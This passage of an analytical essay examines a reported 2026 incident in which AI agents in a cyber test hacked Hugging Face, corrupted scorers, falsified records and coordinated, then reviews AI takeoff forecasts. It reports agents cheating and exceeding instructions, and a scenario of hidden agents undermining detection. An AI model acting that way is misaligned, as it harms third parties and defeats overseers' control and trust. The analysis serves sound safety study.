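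This calculation explains the behaviour only if the agents cared about their marks or had picked up the habit in training under similar rules, since the marks in a test don't change a model's weights. Turner's prediction about reward optimisers concerns models that could complete the task without cheating. Most models on the board had no legitimate way to pass, so the agents that spent days trying to corrupt a scorer are not clear evidence against that prediction.

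OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it gives to customers. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The learned picture readily explains this drop, because it predicts that dispositions depend on context. On the mathematical picture, the new instructions might have changed the agent's goal, or its estimate of what it could get away with. An experiment that varied the instructions and the apparent monitoring separately could help distinguish these explanations.

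### Instrumental reasoning or learned habit

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her own interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She points to the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. She thinks that after another such jump, agents might try to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then recruit more capable successors and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work. She expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She also says the July agents were not trying hard to hide from people.

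A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. The commenter suggested that the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator would help it do so. But the theory of instrumental convergence describes this same behavior, only with a grander final goal. Cotra and the commenter disagree mainly about how far the agents' goals extended.

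The evidence from July suggests that the agents' goals were limited to passing the test they had been given. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. When agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had been told to attack, a leading coordinator on the message board seemed to lose interest in the break-in. An agent trying to pass a test has little reason to take over a company. The pessimist can answer that the agents still broke into a company's systems in pursuit of this narrow goal. Because the tasks were impossible, nothing the agents tried was enough, and they had large budgets to keep trying.

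The way the attack spread favours the learned picture. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them showed that a break-in was possible, and some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. They also organised themselves as people do, with project owners, vetoes and appeals to honour a commitment. The argument Sornette and colleagues published months before the incident could explain this humanlike behaviour. It explains less well why cheating became more common during reinforcement learning, when the human writing the model had learned from had not changed.

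Both readings are therefore partly right. The agents looked for ways to reach a goal, overcame one obstacle after another and treated rules as obstacles. Yet their goal came from the test, and training had rewarded the persistence, the cooperation and the cheating separately. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on results to make models more ruthless, and the trend OpenAI found within a training run supports him more than the attack does. But the trend comes from runs that contributed to one model, and OpenAI selected them because that model had misbehaved.

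### Gaps in the evidence

The July incident is unusually well documented, but outsiders have seen only part of the wider pattern. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Financiarul cites a count of more than 100 incidents across the leading laboratories. METR says that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and refers to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many comparable runs went well.

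Financiarul also reports that OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. We can't tell from the announcement alone whether the model had misbehaved as the July agents did, or whether any misbehaviour came from a stable goal or a habit from training.

The conditions in July were also abnormal. OpenAI had set impossible tasks by accident, reduced its safeguards, and left a gap in the barrier between the agents. This limits what the incident shows about models in ordinary use. But agents at work will also encounter broken tools and requests they cannot fulfil, and few employers will know in advance which requests those are.

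The transcripts also have weaknesses. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The agents' written reasoning seems fairly candid, since they assumed the scorer would not look at it, but the reasons they wrote down may not be what caused them to act. An agent that mentions the scorer may be following a habit of probing its surroundings that training had often rewarded.

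METR's remit did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the account of the rewards relies on OpenAI's review of its own records. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong page about the report, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as those who examine transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address its cause. METR estimates that this could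 take weeks or months.

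## The forecasting record: sudden or gradual arrival

Forecasters call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts weeks or less, and one project may leave all the others behind, while a slow takeoff lasts years and involves many firms. The speed matters because an inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack is useful only if developers are still building similar systems when the inquiry ends. People have argued about takeoff speed since at least 2008, and some wrote down forecasts that can now be checked.

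### The debate of 2008

According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011. Yudkowsky expected an AI to "go FOOM" at some point, meaning that within weeks or hours it would become far more intelligent than anything else around, and would soon produce technology that people would have needed decades to develop. This scenario, the brain in a box in a basement, did not require much computing power.

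Yudkowsky based the forecast on a feedback loop. People use their brains to invent science, but they have not yet used science to redesign their brains. An AI could redesign itself. If its programmers asked it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and it used the old method itself, it could switch to the new one and have a better memory for the next problem. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a very small improvement can turn a process that dies out into one that grows explosively. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction halves about every 1,155 generations. If each leads to 1.0006, it doubles about as often.

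One objection was that each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force and had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence that better brains were not getting drastically harder to evolve, but AI researchers search differently and may run into different obstacles.

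Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, restated the argument in terms of growth rates. A system that improves faster than its rivals will eventually overtake them, however far behind it starts, so with a large enough advantage a single computer could go from below human intelligence to world domination in a few days. Hanson doubted that one system would gain such an advantage. He preferred to reason from economists' long-tested ideas about innovation and complained that Yudkowsky's theory had no clear connection to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that precise predictions would need a much closer fit to the data, but that he was asking only easy questions, such as whether progress would happen to fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff.

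In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody worries that a genius will discover the mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one and conquer the world with the profits. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. So the disagreement about speed was partly about whether a compact theory of intelligence exists.

### The case for a slow takeoff

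In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a simpler argument for gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the economy and warfare almost as much as AGI would. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has.

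Yudkowsky wrote a running response to this essay in September 2021, and he and Christiano then had a conversation. Christiano thought they disagreed less about what a superintelligence would do than about the years before it. He expected weaker systems to have radically changed the world by the time superintelligence arrived. He thought people who expect a fast takeoff imagine a world that still looks fairly normal when one group is about to gain a decisive advantage.

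Progress can also be continuous and still very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the one before. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled how AI might develop as computing power grows. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

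In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether a single AI would take off at all. He expected developers to automate AI research piece by piece and use it to produce many services, each for a limited kind of task. One might translate documents and another design circuits, and neither would need long-term goals of its own. AI would still speed up AI research, but across a whole industry. Companies do now sell AI largely as a service for tasks that customers choose. But a few general models do most of those tasks, whereas Drexler described many specialised services, and companies increasingly run these models as agents.

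### What deep learning did to both forecasts

Hanson was wrong about how specialised AI would have to be. In 2008 he spoke well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. Yudkowsky called almost all of Cyc's contents fake knowledge, since the program could repeat a sentence about Paris without knowing anything about Paris. Yudkowsky's view has held up better. In the first of his two published conversations with Ngo in 2021, he recalled that Hanson had expected each subject to need its own training. GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had thought necessary and was more general than he had expected, which he and Ngo discuss as a point against Hanson. Hanson also thought that the first powerful AIs would be copies of human brains, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this has become less likely because machine learning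 has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

Hanson's view of what AI would be made from has held up better than Yudkowsky's. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* points out that Hanson had stressed computing power and content, roughly what people now call data, and that both have been central to progress since. Yudkowsky had argued from the small size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a modest change in the brain's design. When Hanson pressed him on how large a jump he had in mind, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week, once an AI had the right nanotechnology.

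The same essay lists older forecasts that failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the world would arrive no later than 2010, and in 2001 he thought his own small team could build a transhuman AI, probably by about 2008 or 2010. The essay says that it chose unfavourable examples, and he was about 20 when he made the first forecast. The forecast about his own team is more relevant because it came directly from the belief that intelligence is mainly a matter of insight.

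In the second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky said that his arguments about self-improvement were still correct, but that something less interesting had happened first. Developers could use 10,000 of Google's specialised AI chips on a problem "and actually get progress", he said, an unfamiliar idea in 2008. He added that he had meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would get there. Ngo replied that the original argument had depended on an unstated assumption that nothing else would matter first. He said that the argument was wrong with that assumption included, and that people who had known in 2008 that a surprise was coming should have been less confident in it. He thought the argument about dangerous goals might contain a similar assumption. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was possible, but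 not that anyone could count on it being helpful.

DeepMind's Go programs are the best example of a jump for Yudkowsky's side. In about two years, they went from never having beaten a professional to being far beyond any human player. Yudkowsky has said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. Christiano answers that few companies were competing to build Go programs, and that jumps should be smaller where many firms are already spending heavily.

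The early planners had also expected to need a formal account of ethical behaviour, but language models picked up a usable grasp of what people mean and care about from ordinary text. Liron, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, said in February 2026 that he was giving up the idea that even an AI told to make coffee would try to reorganise the universe, which he called a slight but significant update. Coding agents had turned out to be useful and easy to direct, and they stopped when they finished. But an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their instructions.

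### The olympiad forecast

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano first put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2024 at about 1%, then raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the final odds. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than 4% to one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal above 16%.

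Google and OpenAI both reported gold-medal results in July 2025. The organisers of the original challenge had wanted the AI's code to be public before the contest, but Yudkowsky had said that his forecast was about whether the capability would exist. Christiano later confirmed that it did.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand and judged them by this bet alone would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. If no AI had won, Christiano's weight would have risen only from 50% to about 52%, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano wrote down this rule for updating and then softened it, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

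He had also said that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate. A former medallist added that a gold medal could be easier for a machine than it sounds. In 2015, a specialised program might have scored 35 points out of 42 on problems solvable by brute calculation, without any broad mathematical ability.

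The medal is therefore much stronger evidence for early arrival than for sudden arrival. It also went to two very large companies, which does not fit the basement scenario. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which theories the bet was supposed to test.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried and failed to find a better question. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a training run costing 10 trillion dollars. Christiano did not expect the training run either. They did disagree about the economic doubling, but that may not be settled until very late. A forecast that the world will look fairly normal until a sudden break is hard to test beforehand, because most of what happens before the break fits the gradual forecast too.

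### The trends in 2026

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

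The January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year, and the faster rate by about 17. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

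In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A jump in the newest models' abilities might therefore go undetected, which limits the use of these measurements as evidence about takeoff. Completing half of the tasks is also far short of completing nearly all of them, which an employer would want before leaving an agent unsupervised.

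Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch analysis of data up to December 2025, dates the change to around April 2024. Since then, growth has been roughly steady at 14 to 16 points a year. But the index has no natural unit, so steady growth on it could be accelerating growth on another scale.

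Both trends fit the learned picture's forecast better than they fit a basement project. The spending is also visible. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on equipment and buildings that year, 77% more than the year before. But the learned picture's forecast did not include the faster pace after 2024. Reinforcement learning on reasoning may explain part of the faster pace, in which case a change of method has already altered the trend once.

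### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The laboratories' own figures on automation have risen faster than either trend. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

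An outside test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results.

The share of research done by AI is by itself a poor guide to how fast research goes. Suppose AI does a fraction *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times at 26%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. The share could rise smoothly while the speed hardly changed for years and then rose sharply. Real research would not follow this formula exactly, because experiments take computing time however quickly someone designs them.

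For progress to accelerate, research also has to speed up by more than the problems get harder. If every doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third 6.75. The whole infinite series takes 48 months, so the formula gives unlimited ability within four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction, with the threshold at the point where research gets harder exactly as fast as it speeds up. The laboratories' percentages aren't enough to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

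A steady trend so far therefore can't rule out a later jump. Christiano would still expect a warning, because he argued that AI would become useful for AI research at about the same time as for other work, and that the resulting feedback loop would speed up research slightly before it sped it up greatly. Yudkowsky once suggested that an AI might have something like a built-in sense for code, which people lack, and so become a superb programmer early on. Today's models learned to program largely from human code and use human tools, as Christiano's account would suggest, but programming is also one of the things they do best.

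If Christiano is right, capability measures should rise faster as automation grows. Epoch's index has not clearly accelerated since 2024, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But most of the reported rise in Claude's share came between February and August 2026, and models trained with Claude's help may not have been released yet.

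### How forecasters use the two pictures now

Many current forecasts extend the trends. Anthropic says that if the horizon keeps growing at the present rate, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later, in 2050 if it arrives this century. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The gap between 2032 and 2050 is thus partly due to the definition and partly due to uncertainty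 about how far a trend in test results carries over to whole jobs.

These forecasters mostly rely on the learned picture for the next few years, whatever they expect afterwards. Some think the trend itself will lead to an intelligence explosion once AI does most of the research, so their forecasts eventually return to the older, mathematical picture.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes still defends something close to the 2008 scenario. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run it at human level. A small group could then go from unimpressive results to superintelligence very quickly. In his February 2026 conversation with Liron, he put the chance of catastrophe at 90% when pressed for a number. He didn't think language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves.

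Byrnes anticipates the objection that if a much more powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. One reader of his essay expects a slower takeoff but still gave a reason to take new approaches seriously. A training run that used about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly 200,000 dollars in 2025, and the reader expected the price to fall to about 30,000 within five years. Many small groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from Byrnes's premises, arguing that if language models will not lead to AGI, their success is no reason to expect the missing idea within the next ten years.

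The smooth curves of METR and Epoch are little evidence against Byrnes, because they track language models, which he doesn't expect to surpass the human brain. His forecast would matter less if language models did so before the kind of AI he has in mind. Liron already sees them on course to overtake the brain steadily, without a new paradigm.
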